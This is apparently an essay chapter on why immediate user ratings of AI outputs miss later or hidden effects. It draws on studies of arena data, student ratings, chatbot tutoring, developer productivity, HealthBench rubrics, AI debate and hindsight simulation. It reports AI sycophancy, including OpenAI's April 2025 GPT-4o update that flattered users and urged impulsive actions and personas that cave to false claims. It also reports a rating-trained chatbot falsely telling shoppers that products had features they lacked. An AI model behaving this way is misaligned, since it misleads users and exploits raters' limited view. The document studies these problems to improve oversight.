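Developers can also use the arena to learn what its users ask for. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the arena's data, while 83 models with publicly available weights together received about 30%. Prompts also sometimes recur, and 7.3% of the prompts that Cohere received from the arena in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

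To see how much such data might help, the researchers trained three versions of a small model that differed only in the share of training examples from the arena. They compared each version with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult arena prompts. They also tested each version on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Share of arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
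|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while general knowledge stayed about the same or fell slightly. Arena objected that a language model had judged the ArenaHard answers, so the experiment did not measure human votes. This is a fair objection to claims about leaderboard scores. A multiple-choice test is also a narrow measure, because a model can get better at explaining things or following instructions without knowing more facts. The results show that arena data can greatly improve performance on arena-style prompts without improving general knowledge, but leave open whether the new answers only looked better.

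The same uncertainty applies to FLUX.2-dev, the image generator that Arena trained partly on its users' votes. Its high rank on Arena's own leaderboard is good evidence that Arena users like its images. To find out whether the images also match their prompts more accurately, someone would have to count the objects and check the colours, using a test that wasn't used in training.

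## Effects that appear after the rating is given

Some effects of an AI output do not exist yet when the user rates it. If a chatbot helps a student revise, the value of that help depends partly on what the student can do next term, which even a careful expert cannot observe at that point. By contrast, someone can check right away whether an image matches its prompt by counting the objects in it.

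### Late effects and effects that are hard to trace

A specialist could find a hidden defect, such as a security flaw, at the time of the rating, but can only predict a late effect, such as how a revision plan will change an exam result. The prediction may be accurate if the specialist knows how similar cases turned out. An engineer can tell from a drawing that a balcony will collapse because engineers have studied many earlier collapses. An expert who has never learned how earlier revision plans turned out has much less evidence on which to base a prediction.

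Even after an effect has appeared, a rater may not be able to tell what caused it. Israel listed immediate and identifiable effects separately, and an effect can be one without the other. Suppose a revision plan raises exam scores by two points on average, and the scores of similar students have a standard deviation of 15 points. A student who gets 68 can't tell whether the plan helped, because sleep, the choice of questions and a good teacher also affect the score. A researcher who randomly assigned students to use the plan or not would need nearly 900 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

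### Student ratings of professors

Universities have long had this problem, because students usually rate a course before they have used what they learned in it. In *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, Carrell and West (2010) used the records of 10,534 students at the United States Air Force Academy to compare professors' ratings with their students' results in later courses.

The academy assigned students to calculus classes at random and required them to take later courses that build on calculus, such as physics and aeronautics, even if they planned to major in the humanities. At most universities the comparison would be unfair, because strong students may choose certain professors and weak students may drop the subject. All the academy's calculus classes had the same syllabus and exam. Each professor marked every student's answers to certain exam questions, so a lenient professor could not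 raise only their own students' marks.

Carrell and West estimated how much each professor contributed to students' results in calculus and in the later courses. Both contributions were small. A one-standard-deviation difference in professor quality changed students' results by about 0.05 standard deviations in each case.

Students gave higher ratings to professors who contributed more to calculus results and lower ratings to those who contributed more to results in later courses. A professor who scored one point higher for helping students learn was 0.54 standard deviations above other professors in contribution to calculus results and 0.45 below them in contribution to later results. All six rating questions that Carrell and West report showed this pattern, although three of the six negative links were significant only at the 10% level. The calculus professor whose students did worst in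 later courses had the sixth-best student ratings.

The conflict between early and later results is uncertain. When Carrell and West ranked professors by their contributions to early results and to later ones, the two rankings had a correlation of −0.68. But the variances and covariance in their main statistical model imply a correlation of only about −0.15, and the covariance was not significantly different from zero. It is safer to conclude that ratings failed to identify the professors whose students later did best than to conclude that popular professors harmed their students.

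The cause is also unclear. Professors saw the exam in advance, and less experienced ones may have taught more closely to it, while senior ones taught the subject more broadly. Carrell and West also suggest that students with disappointing calculus marks may have worked harder afterwards. In that case, some professors got credit for later results that came partly from this extra effort rather than from their teaching.

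### Practising mathematics with a chatbot

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested for a similar problem with AI in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. In study sessions, nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey practised mathematics with their notes and textbook, then took an exam without any help. The researchers also randomly gave some students an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4 for the practice, and others a version built with teachers' input that gave hints instead of answers. The table compares both groups with students who had no AI.

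| AI available during practice | Practice results | Exam results |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 48% better | 17% worse |
| Tutor that gave hints | 127% better | About the same |

The harm appeared quickly, in the exam that followed practice in each study session, but students did not recognise it. According to Bastani and colleagues, they often asked the ordinary chatbot for solutions and copied them, but did not think this had reduced their learning or exam performance. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* reports that even high-achieving students were too optimistic about their learning. Students could not tell from their own exam results how they would have done without the chatbot.

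Both chatbots looked much better than a textbook in the practice results, although neither improved the exam results. The tutor ranked above the ordinary chat in practice, as it did on the exam. A pairwise comparison based on practice would therefore have identified the less harmful chatbot, but an absolute rating would have overstated the value of both.

GPT-4 is now old, but students seem to have learned less because they copied answers, and a more accurate chatbot would give them more correct answers to copy. But *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) found that AI tutoring improved learning in an experiment with 334 university students preparing for an exam. A tutor's effect may depend more on how students use it than on the quality of any single answer, which is all a typical preference rating covers.

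### Research ideas before and after the experiment

The value of a research idea, like that of a charity's five-year plan, depends on what happens when people carry it out, but a research idea can produce results within months. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) used this shorter wait to compare experts' ratings of the same ideas before and after execution.

Forty-three researchers each tested a randomly assigned idea for a new way of prompting language models. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments and wrote short papers about them. Expert reviewers then judged the papers and code without knowing where the ideas had come from. Other experts had already rated the original proposals in an earlier study. The table gives the average scores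 out of 10.

| Quality | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four qualities as proposals, but lower on all four as finished projects. With only 43 projects, the lower final scores could be due to chance. However, the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every quality.

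The reviewers of the proposals missed both late effects and hidden defects. Whether a method worked was a late effect, because nobody could observe it until someone had tried the method, and several reviewers made their praise conditional on good results. The hidden defects were weaknesses already in the proposals. Reviewers of the finished papers complained about missing comparisons with earlier methods and heavy computing requirements, which the first reviewers had almost entirely overlooked. Running the experiment made these defects easier to notice, but a more careful reading might have found some of them earlier.

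Differences in execution probably explain only part of the result. Researchers spent an average of 94 hours on each AI idea and 113 on each human one, but reviewers found the code equally good and the projects about equally faithful to the original ideas. Six AI ideas called for people to judge a model's outputs, but the researchers used software instead to save time and money. Excluding these six ideas did not change the main conclusions.

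Current models may produce ideas that hold up better when executed, but the finding about raters is more lasting. Scores before and after execution correlated only weakly in most cases. The raters were already experts in the field, so recruiting experts would not have solved the problem. The later scores are also ratings, and although they draw on experimental results, they don't measure whether other scientists went on to use the work.

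### Developers' estimates of their own speed

Sometimes people can't trace an effect even when it is complete by the time they judge it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 16 programmers who worked on large software projects they knew well. The researchers, from the evaluation organisation METR, randomly allowed or banned AI for each of 246 real tasks that the programmers wanted to do. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

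Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Before starting, the programmers had predicted that AI would reduce the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had reduced the time by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had also expected large time savings, of 39% and 38% respectively.

Suppose a task would take 100 minutes without AI and takes 119 with it. The programmer knows only the second figure. If they believe that AI reduces task time by 20%, they would conclude that the task would have taken about 149 minutes without it (119 / 0.8). The programmers in the trial reported their own times for each task, so they knew how long they had spent on tasks with and without AI. But the tasks differed in difficulty, which made the effect of AI hard to see without a statistical comparison.

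The trial is weak evidence about AI's current effect on programming, because the tools have changed a lot since early 2025. Becker and colleagues also warned that their results might not apply to other settings or later models. Their participants were very experienced programmers working on mature projects with strict standards, and fewer than half had used Cursor before. The trial is better evidence that skilled users can misjudge a tool's effect on their work even after using it repeatedly.

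The programmers could still reasonably like the tools, since someone may prefer a slower method that takes less effort. But a company that asked them whether AI saved time would have got the wrong answer, even if it asked again after the project ended.

### Approval of sycophantic answers

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user instead of being accurate or giving useful criticism. Users can enjoy agreement immediately, but much of the harm comes later or goes unnoticed. Suppose a chatbot tells someone that their complaint against a friend is fair and they don't need to apologise. They feel better that evening but may lose the friend over the following months. Even then, they may blame the friend's stubbornness instead of the advice.

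*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) reports two experiments on AI advice about interpersonal conflicts. Participants rated a sycophantic model's answers as higher in quality than a less sycophantic model's. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more likely to say they would use it again. But its answers made them less willing to repair the conflict.

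The sycophantic answers mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may explain why people were less willing to repair the relationship. However, people may act differently from how they intended after a night's sleep. Repairing a relationship is also not always the right choice, for example if the other person is abusive. The results show that people can prefer advice that makes them less willing to make peace, but not how many relationships suffer as a result.

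### The accuracy-approval gap

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared users' opinions of a model with its accuracy and its effect on their work. They gave GPT-5.4-mini four personas. They told the objective persona to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful, the soft-sycophantic persona to be supportive and criticise only gently, and the hard-sycophantic persona to agree even at the expense of accuracy. The baseline persona had no such instructions.

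The four personas did about equally well on a general knowledge test with neutral questions, but they differed when a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. The objective persona finished with 81.9% of its answers correct, compared with 59.6% for the baseline and 8.7% for the hard-sycophantic persona.

In the first user study, 200 people discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. In the second, 198 other people wrote two emails and revised them with feedback from a persona. Another AI model, which was not told which persona had given the feedback, graded the drafts from 0 to 5. The table shows the main results, with satisfaction reported as the adjusted difference from the objective persona on a five-point scale.

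| Persona | Accuracy under pressure | Satisfaction in discussions | Gain in email score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | Reference | 0.34 |
| Baseline | 59.6% | 0.64 higher | 0.29 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 44.7% | 0.47 higher | 0.32 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 8.7% | 0.52 higher | 0.24 |

People were significantly less satisfied with the objective persona than with any of the others, and found it less respectful. They also trusted it less than the baseline. After adjusting for the quality of the first drafts, Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in final writing quality. The estimated difference between the objective persona and the baseline was 0.03 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.13 to 0.18. A large difference on these emails is therefore unlikely, but writing a complaint about the wrong headphones may be too easy a task to show the value of frank criticism.

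These results do not show that anyone preferred a wrong answer to a right one. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy in simulated conversations, satisfaction in policy discussions, and writing quality in a different group of people. Whether a four-day week is a good idea is also a matter of opinion, so a persona that disagreed with a participant was not necessarily more accurate. The study also did not separate disagreement from tone, so people may have disliked being contradicted or may have found the objective persona cold.

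Neither sycophantic persona scored significantly higher than the baseline on satisfaction, respect or trust. The baseline was already quite sycophantic. When a user said they liked a piece of work, the baseline's feedback became more positive in 94.7% of non-tied comparisons, compared with 65.2% for the objective persona. Users choosing between the baseline and the hard-sycophantic persona might therefore show little preference, even though the latter gave in to false claims far more often.

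### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had this problem with an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which it released on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked useful separately, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that the user ratings had probably made the sycophancy worse. OpenAI did not report a test that isolated the effect of the ratings.

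Before the release, the model generally did well on OpenAI's standard sets of test prompts. The company also gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares a new version with the current one. Their ratings, choices between answers and usage suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were mostly about tone and style, and they did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy. The company gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' doubts, and later called this "the wrong call".

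By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

GPT‑4o's sycophancy became clear within days, so it was not a very late effect. The ratings probably didn't reveal it partly because each one covered a single answer, while the sycophancy was a pattern across many. A user who is told that their business plan is excellent has little reason to object, because it may well be. If they hear the same about five plans, two of them obviously bad, they can see that the praise means nothing. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, similarly said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

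OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also said it would block a release over problems with a model's behaviour or personality even if the A/B tests looked good, and that it planned to let volunteers try some versions early. These measures address what went wrong, but neither account could show whether they would work.

The first account also included a promise to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight. This should help with users who grow tired of flattery, but less with people like the Turkish students, who did not notice they had learned less, or the programmers, who still believed after finishing that AI had saved them time.

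### When immediate satisfaction is enough

One objection is that immediate satisfaction is part of quality. Someone who has had a terrible day may want sympathy more than a list of their mistakes. Respect matters too, and a tutor can't teach students who stop using it because of its criticism. Naveed and Fain's participants may have been reporting a real fault in the objective persona. Developers who ignored such ratings could easily produce accurate models that people don't want to use.

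The reply is right, but it leaves open how much of the total value is immediate. Suppose an output has an immediate value N and a later value L, and that its total value is N + L. Let k be the standard deviation of L divided by that of N, and let ρ be the correlation between them. Even if a rating measures N perfectly, its correlation with the total value is

(1 + kρ) / √(1 + k² + 2kρ)

The table gives some examples.

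| Later value compared with immediate value | k | ρ | Correlation of rating with total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varies much less, and is unrelated | 0.2 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Varies equally, and is unrelated | 1 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Varies three times as much, and tends to rise with it | 3 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Varies three times as much, and is unrelated | 3 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Varies three times as much, and tends to fall as it rises | 3 | −0.3 | 0.03 |

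A funny birthday message may have later effects, but they hardly differ from one funny message to another, so the user's enjoyment is enough to choose between them. When a student enjoys a clear explanation and also remembers it, the student's satisfaction is useful evidence of the explanation's later value, although it measures only the immediate value.

The professors in Carrell and West's study differed from one another about as much in their contributions to early results as in their contributions to later ones, so k is close to 1. If a university valued both contributions equally, a perfect measure of the early contribution would have a correlation with the total of 0.65 when ρ is −0.15, and 0.40 when ρ is −0.68. Student ratings would have a lower correlation, because they measure even the early contribution imperfectly.

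Immediate ratings alone are not enough to estimate k or ρ, so someone has to follow up at least a sample of cases and compare the later results with the original ratings. The relationship between the two may also depend on how the answer is used. A worked solution to an equation could save an engineer an hour with no later harm, while a student who copies it may do worse in the exam. Both might give it a thumbs up, but the engineer's rating would better reflect its total value.

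## Whether rubrics, evidence and later ratings make judgements more accurate

Researchers could follow engineers and students for months to learn which worked solutions helped them, but developers often need ratings sooner. Developers can instead try to make outputs easier to judge. If specificity and access to evidence make ratings accurate, then clearer criteria, better evidence and knowledge of later consequences should all improve ratings.

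Users find it hard to judge advice on a persistent symptom, because they have little to check it against and its effects appear late. Suppose a 50-year-old tells two chatbots that their bowel habits changed six weeks ago. Chatbot A warmly explains that stress and diet often cause such changes, and suggests more fibre. A worried user could easily vote for A over Chatbot B, which replies in three flat sentences that a change lasting this long needs a medical examination, and asks about bleeding and weight loss.

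### Rubrics and HealthBench

A rubric replaces one overall score with separate criteria, each worth a number of points. A grader decides whether the answer meets each criterion and adds up the points. A short rubric for the bowel symptom might look like this:

| Criterion | Points | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises seeing a doctor about a change that has lasted for weeks | +8 | Not met | Met |
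| Asks about bleeding or weight loss | +5 | Not met | Met |
| Mentions common harmless causes | +3 | Met | Not met |
| Implies that the user can safely wait | −7 | Met | Not met |
| Total | | −4 | 13 |

A grader may still prefer A's tone, but that preference affects the total only if a criterion covers tone. The rubric also gives graders some of its author's knowledge. A grader without medical training might not notice that A never mentioned a doctor, but could easily check whether it did after reading the first criterion.

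OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) applies this method to 5,000 health conversations. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians across 60 countries helped develop it, and physicians wrote the rubrics. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion covers one expectation, such as factual accuracy or referring an urgent case, and has a positive or negative point value.

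*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 of the physicians on whether answers met particular criteria. Nearly all cases had exactly two graders, and the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They marked 77% of criteria as met, so two graders marking criteria as met at random at that rate would disagree about 35% of the time (2 × 0.77 × 0.23). The physicians therefore agreed more often than expected by chance, but a rubric did not make their verdicts uniform.

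Missing information was one of the few things that clearly predicted disagreement. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the user had left out context or phrased the question ambiguously, compared with 13.4% where only the medicine was uncertain and 13.2% where neither problem was present. This supports the view that access to evidence matters, but these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Some of the rest could come from individual physicians grading inconsistently, which can't be checked because no physician graded the same case twice.

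Agreement would not prove the criteria right, and later reviewers have found faults in them. For *JHealthBench-L* (2026), clinicians reviewed a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench and flagged 67 items. Roughly a third of the problems came from the original criteria, and the rest mostly from translation or adaptation. In one rubric, for a 50-year-old who asked which screenings to have, two criteria rewarded listing screenings for other conditions and giving general lifestyle advice, while others penalised straying from the question. The reviewer replaced one of the two with a criterion that rewards explaining that a persistent change in bowel habit calls for a medical visit instead of screening.

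*GAPS* (2025), which introduces a rival benchmark, criticises HealthBench because it gives no clear reason for weighting one criterion above another and does not formally link its criteria to medical evidence. Kaul and Khurshid (2026) argue more broadly in *Position* that medical AI researchers treat expert opinion and guidelines as the truth when they could use records of how real patients fared after treatment. Even precise criteria can be wrong if the opinion behind them is mistaken.

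Evidence that rubrics make ratings more accurate is limited, and much of it concerns AI judges. *ResearchQA* (2025) gave AI judges rubrics for answers to scholarly questions. Without the rubrics, the best judge's agreement with experts was 12.7 percentage points below the experts' agreement with each other, and the rubrics reduced this gap to 9.6 points. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying the rubrics made AI judges agree more with one another but no more with people.

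Dividing a task into parts may also help only when the parts cover the whole task. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini break difficult questions into smaller ones and pass the ones it was unsure of to people. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts and by 10 points on factual questions that required a search, but made no difference in three tests of whether people could detect deception. Xu and colleagues suggest that the smaller questions covered the subject of a conversation but not whether the speaker was deceptive. The gains also include GPT-5-mini's contribution, since it answered the easier parts and combined the results.

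### Evidence that a rater can check

A rubric tells raters what to look for, but they still need a way to check for it. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of supporting information in an experiment with 162 people. Each participant judged 15 AI-generated answers to questions about articles on threatened animals, such as where a study took place. About 30% of the answers were plausible but wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw its three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw an explanation by another AI model.

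| Supporting information | Seconds per correct judgement | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Trust in the AI answers, out of 7 | Wrong answers accepted (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | 4.1 | 26% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | 4.3 | 19% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | 5.4 | 60% |

The last column follows from the published averages. If people accept a share c of the correct answers and a share w of the wrong ones, they accept 0.7c + 0.3w of all answers, and their accuracy is 0.7c + 0.3(1 − w). Subtracting one from the other gives

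w = (0.3 + acceptance − accuracy) / 0.6

The groups' overall accuracy did not differ significantly, but the people who read AI explanations missed far more errors, which they partly offset by rejecting almost no correct answers. If they behaved the same way when errors were rarer, they would be more accurate overall than readers of the full article once the AI was right more than about 82% of the time, but they would still accept more than half of the wrong answers. They were also as confident in their judgements as the other groups.

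The experiment may exaggerate the harm from AI explanations in general. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had instructed that AI to justify the answer. A model instructed to look for errors might mislead people less. Supporting information made no significant difference to how accurately people judged short facts, but people with the full article judged lists and summaries significantly more accurately than those with AI explanations.

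In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) found a similar difference between evidence and verdicts. They asked people to check the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini models, and compared no help with nine kinds of AI help. On the 280 sentences about which their AI fact-checker was least certain, only search results with quoted evidence significantly improved people's accuracy, to 73.3%.

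When the AI fact-checker's verdict was correct, this evidence raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped people more when the AI was right, but made them significantly less accurate when it was wrong.

In a later round, when the pool of raters had more practice, evidence no longer significantly improved accuracy on the difficult sentences. Showing raters the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them significantly less accurate. Unassisted accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Practised raters had probably learned to find the useful sources themselves, in which case the AI had less to add.

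An AI's recommendations can still help if the AI is accurate enough and people check them. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for reviewing cases in which a court may rule against someone who has not responded to a claim. The assistant made a recommendation on each legal requirement and was more accurate than unassisted reviewers on every one. Reviewers who used it accepted some of its mistakes but caught most, and its correct advice helped them more than its errors hurt them.

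For the user with the bowel symptom, a paragraph from a clinical guideline could be more useful than an AI's assurance that chatbot A is right. If the guideline recommends an examination after six weeks, the user can see that A's advice conflicts with it. This helps them judge whether the advice follows good practice, but they still can't tell what the examination would find or whether a visit would have changed their health.

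### Critiques and debate

A critique is a second model's list of possible faults in an output. It can save a rater time, because checking whether line 40 of a program mishandles an empty list is easier than searching the whole program for faults. But the critique can also include invented faults, which the rater has to recognise.

Jain and colleagues report that CriticGPT, an early critic OpenAI trained in 2024, outperformed individual people, but that people working with it did no better than the critic alone. They also note that its developers described a trade-off between comprehensiveness and hallucination. A critic that reports more possible faults may catch more real ones but also invent more.

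In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge chooses between them. Each debater can challenge the other's mistakes, so the judge may learn of a fault that neither would mention on its own. Researchers often compare debate with "consultancy", in which one model argues for a single answer, which may be right or wrong, and the judge asks it questions.

Khan and colleagues (2024) tested debates about texts that the debaters could read but the judge could not. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive helped further. The paper also reviews other early work, which found that when judges had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently do better than letting judges answer directly.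 This suggests that debate is most useful when it gives judges evidence they could not otherwise see.

Carro and colleagues ran experiments with 507 people. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known facts about science and technology, in three turns of up to 100 words each. About half of the participants began with a false general belief about the topic. Debate raised participants' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

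The improvement from debate, from 38 to 53 correct judgements out of 92, was statistically significant, but guessing would give 50% accuracy on average and could easily produce 53 correct judgements. Accuracy would also have moved towards 50% if the debate had merely made people with false beliefs unsure. Combining the votes of several judges raised final accuracy to 62.5%, or 65.3% when confident judges were given more weight. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not improve accuracy further.

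In Jain and colleagues' debate experiment, people saw two AI arguments for opposite verdicts on a sentence. Each side argued once, without answering the other, so neither could point out specific mistakes in the other's argument. People were no more accurate than without help, whether the AI's original verdict was right or wrong. The researchers suggest that people may have ignored the arguments.

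A single advocate can make a judge more confident without making them more accurate. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that judges assessed claims about COVID-19 more accurately after debate than after consultancy, in which a single advocate argues one side. When the consultant argued against a judge's initial belief, accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7%. Consultancy also tended to raise judges' confidence whether or not they were right. After the debates in Carro and colleagues' study, by contrast, confident judgements were more often correct. Those with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were correct 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judgements.

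In the bowel example, one debater could argue that stress and diet often cause such changes, and the other could reply that this does not rule out something serious. The user would then learn what was missing from chatbot A's answer. But if both debaters overlooked the possibility that a new medicine had caused the change, the user would not hear of it. Two copies of the same model are especially likely to overlook the same thing.

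### Ratings after simulated consequences

Rubrics, evidence and debate all help someone judge an answer before its effects appear. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, proposed showing raters a simulation of those effects. They call the method Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, and it works as follows:

1. A user asks a chatbot for advice and reads its answer.
2. The user decides what to do.
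3. A simulation predicts what happens next. It works from the user's decision and the facts of the situation, without relying on what the chatbot told the user.
4. A rater sees the predicted outcome and then rates the chatbot's advice.
5. The developer trains the chatbot on this later rating instead of an immediate one.

Liang and colleagues tested the method on chatbots that advised shoppers about products whose features the shoppers could not see. During training, a language model played both the shopper and the rater. When the researchers trained a chatbot on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose but shoppers made worse purchases. In one example, the chatbot falsely claimed that two products had the 8K screen resolution the shopper wanted.

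They then asked 200 people to use a chatbot trained in one of the two ways. Participants rated it after deciding whether to buy a product. Those who bought one then learned whether it met their requirements, and everyone rated the chatbot again. Real value ranged from −1 for buying an unsuitable product to 1 for buying the cheapest suitable one, with 0 for buying nothing.

| Chatbot's training | Immediate rating, out of 5 | Later rating, out of 5 | Real value | Regret rate |
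|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight ratings | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost the same for the two chatbots, although one gave much more useful advice. The later ratings clearly distinguished them. Participants had the same knowledge and advice both times, so the difference came from seeing the outcome. This strongly supports the claim that access to evidence matters, but shopping is a favourable case because a product either has the feature or lacks it, and buyers learned which at once. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture complex processes with several stages.

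### When the simulation is wrong

Liang and colleagues argue that the method can work even if the simulation contains mistakes. A chatbot cannot get a better rating by describing a television dishonestly, because the simulation does not use the chatbot's description to decide what the television can do.

That removes one incentive to mislead users, but not every incentive to give bad advice. The chatbot's answer still affects what the user decides. If the simulation consistently makes one decision look better than it is, training will favour answers that lead users to that decision, even if those answers contain no false statements.

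Suppose that 3% of people with the bowel symptom have an illness, that delaying treatment would lower their wellbeing by 100 points, and that seeing a doctor lowers everyone's wellbeing by 2 points. Waiting then lowers wellbeing by 3 points on average, so chatbot B's advice to see a doctor is better. If the simulation uses a risk of 1% instead, the average loss from waiting appears to be only 1 point, and average ratings will favour chatbot A's advice to wait. More raters would not correct this, because they would all see outcomes from the same simulation.

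The method can fail even if the simulated risk is accurate. If each rater sees only one possible future for the user, about 97 in 100 will see the symptom pass without harm, and they may reasonably prefer A's advice to an unnecessary appointment. A pairwise vote would then favour A by 97 to 3, because it counts preferences without measuring how badly the other three patients fared. Developers could instead show every rater the full range of outcomes, or average ratings that reflect how severe the harm is.

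### Which aids raise accuracy and which raise confidence

The experiments partly support the main claim. Quoted evidence improved fact-checking until raters had more practice, and learning the outcome made ratings of shopping advice much more informative. Debate with several turns made people more accurate than they were at first, though their final accuracy was modest. In each case, raters received information they could use to reconsider an answer.

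Showing people an AI's conclusion had less consistent effects. It helped the court reviewers, whose assistant was more accurate than they were, but justifications of wrong answers made people trust the AI more and notice fewer of its mistakes. Consultancy made judges more confident but not more accurate. A developer who chooses an aid by asking raters whether it helped could therefore choose the wrong one.

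The effect of rubrics on accuracy is harder to judge, because researchers have mostly measured whether raters agree with each other, not whether their verdicts match later results. Rubrics should help most when a grader can check each criterion and the criteria cover most of what matters.

### The multitask objection

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom argued in "Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses" (1991) that when an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks, paying for measured results may draw effort away from the others. For example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity. A fixed wage can therefore be better than rewarding only what the employer can measure.

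A developer that trains a medical chatbot on a rubric faces a similar choice. Suppose the value of the chatbot's advice is how well it meets the criteria multiplied by how well it fits the user's circumstances. Both start at zero. Each week of work raises one of them by a point, and the developer has ten weeks. Spending five weeks on each gives a value of 5 × 5 = 25. If a reward for rubric scores leads the developer to spend nine weeks on the criteria and one on the user's circumstances, the rubric score almost doubles, but the value falls to 9 × 1 = 9.

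Improving one quality of an answer can also worsen another. The original HealthBench criteria that rewarded lists of other screenings could have encouraged long answers in which a user might miss the one urgent instruction. Kaul and Khurshid describe an earlier version of this problem in medicine, where by the 1990s clinical trials often focused on intermediate results, such as the level of a substance in the blood, instead of outcomes that mattered more to patients, such as deaths from heart disease.

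The main reply is that overall ratings have the same weakness. A user's vote rewards only the part of an answer's quality that the user notices, and Israel's competition surrogates have the same limit when clients cannot recognise better work. Chatbot A could win votes with a reassuring tone without mentioning a doctor. A rubric that checks for this omission rewards something important that the vote would miss, so abandoning the rubric would not make the incentives more complete.

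The objection is still a good reason to limit how strongly a rubric affects training. A developer can use some criteria only to check finished models, change them from time to time, and ask experts to look for problems that none of the criteria cover. One improvement may also lead to another, since a chatbot that learns to ask about warning signs may be able to use the answers to fit its advice to the user.

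These precautions help less when the criteria cover very little of what matters, as with a charity's five-year plan. Training a model to include a budget and a timetable would produce plans with both, but the charity would still have little idea which plan to choose.
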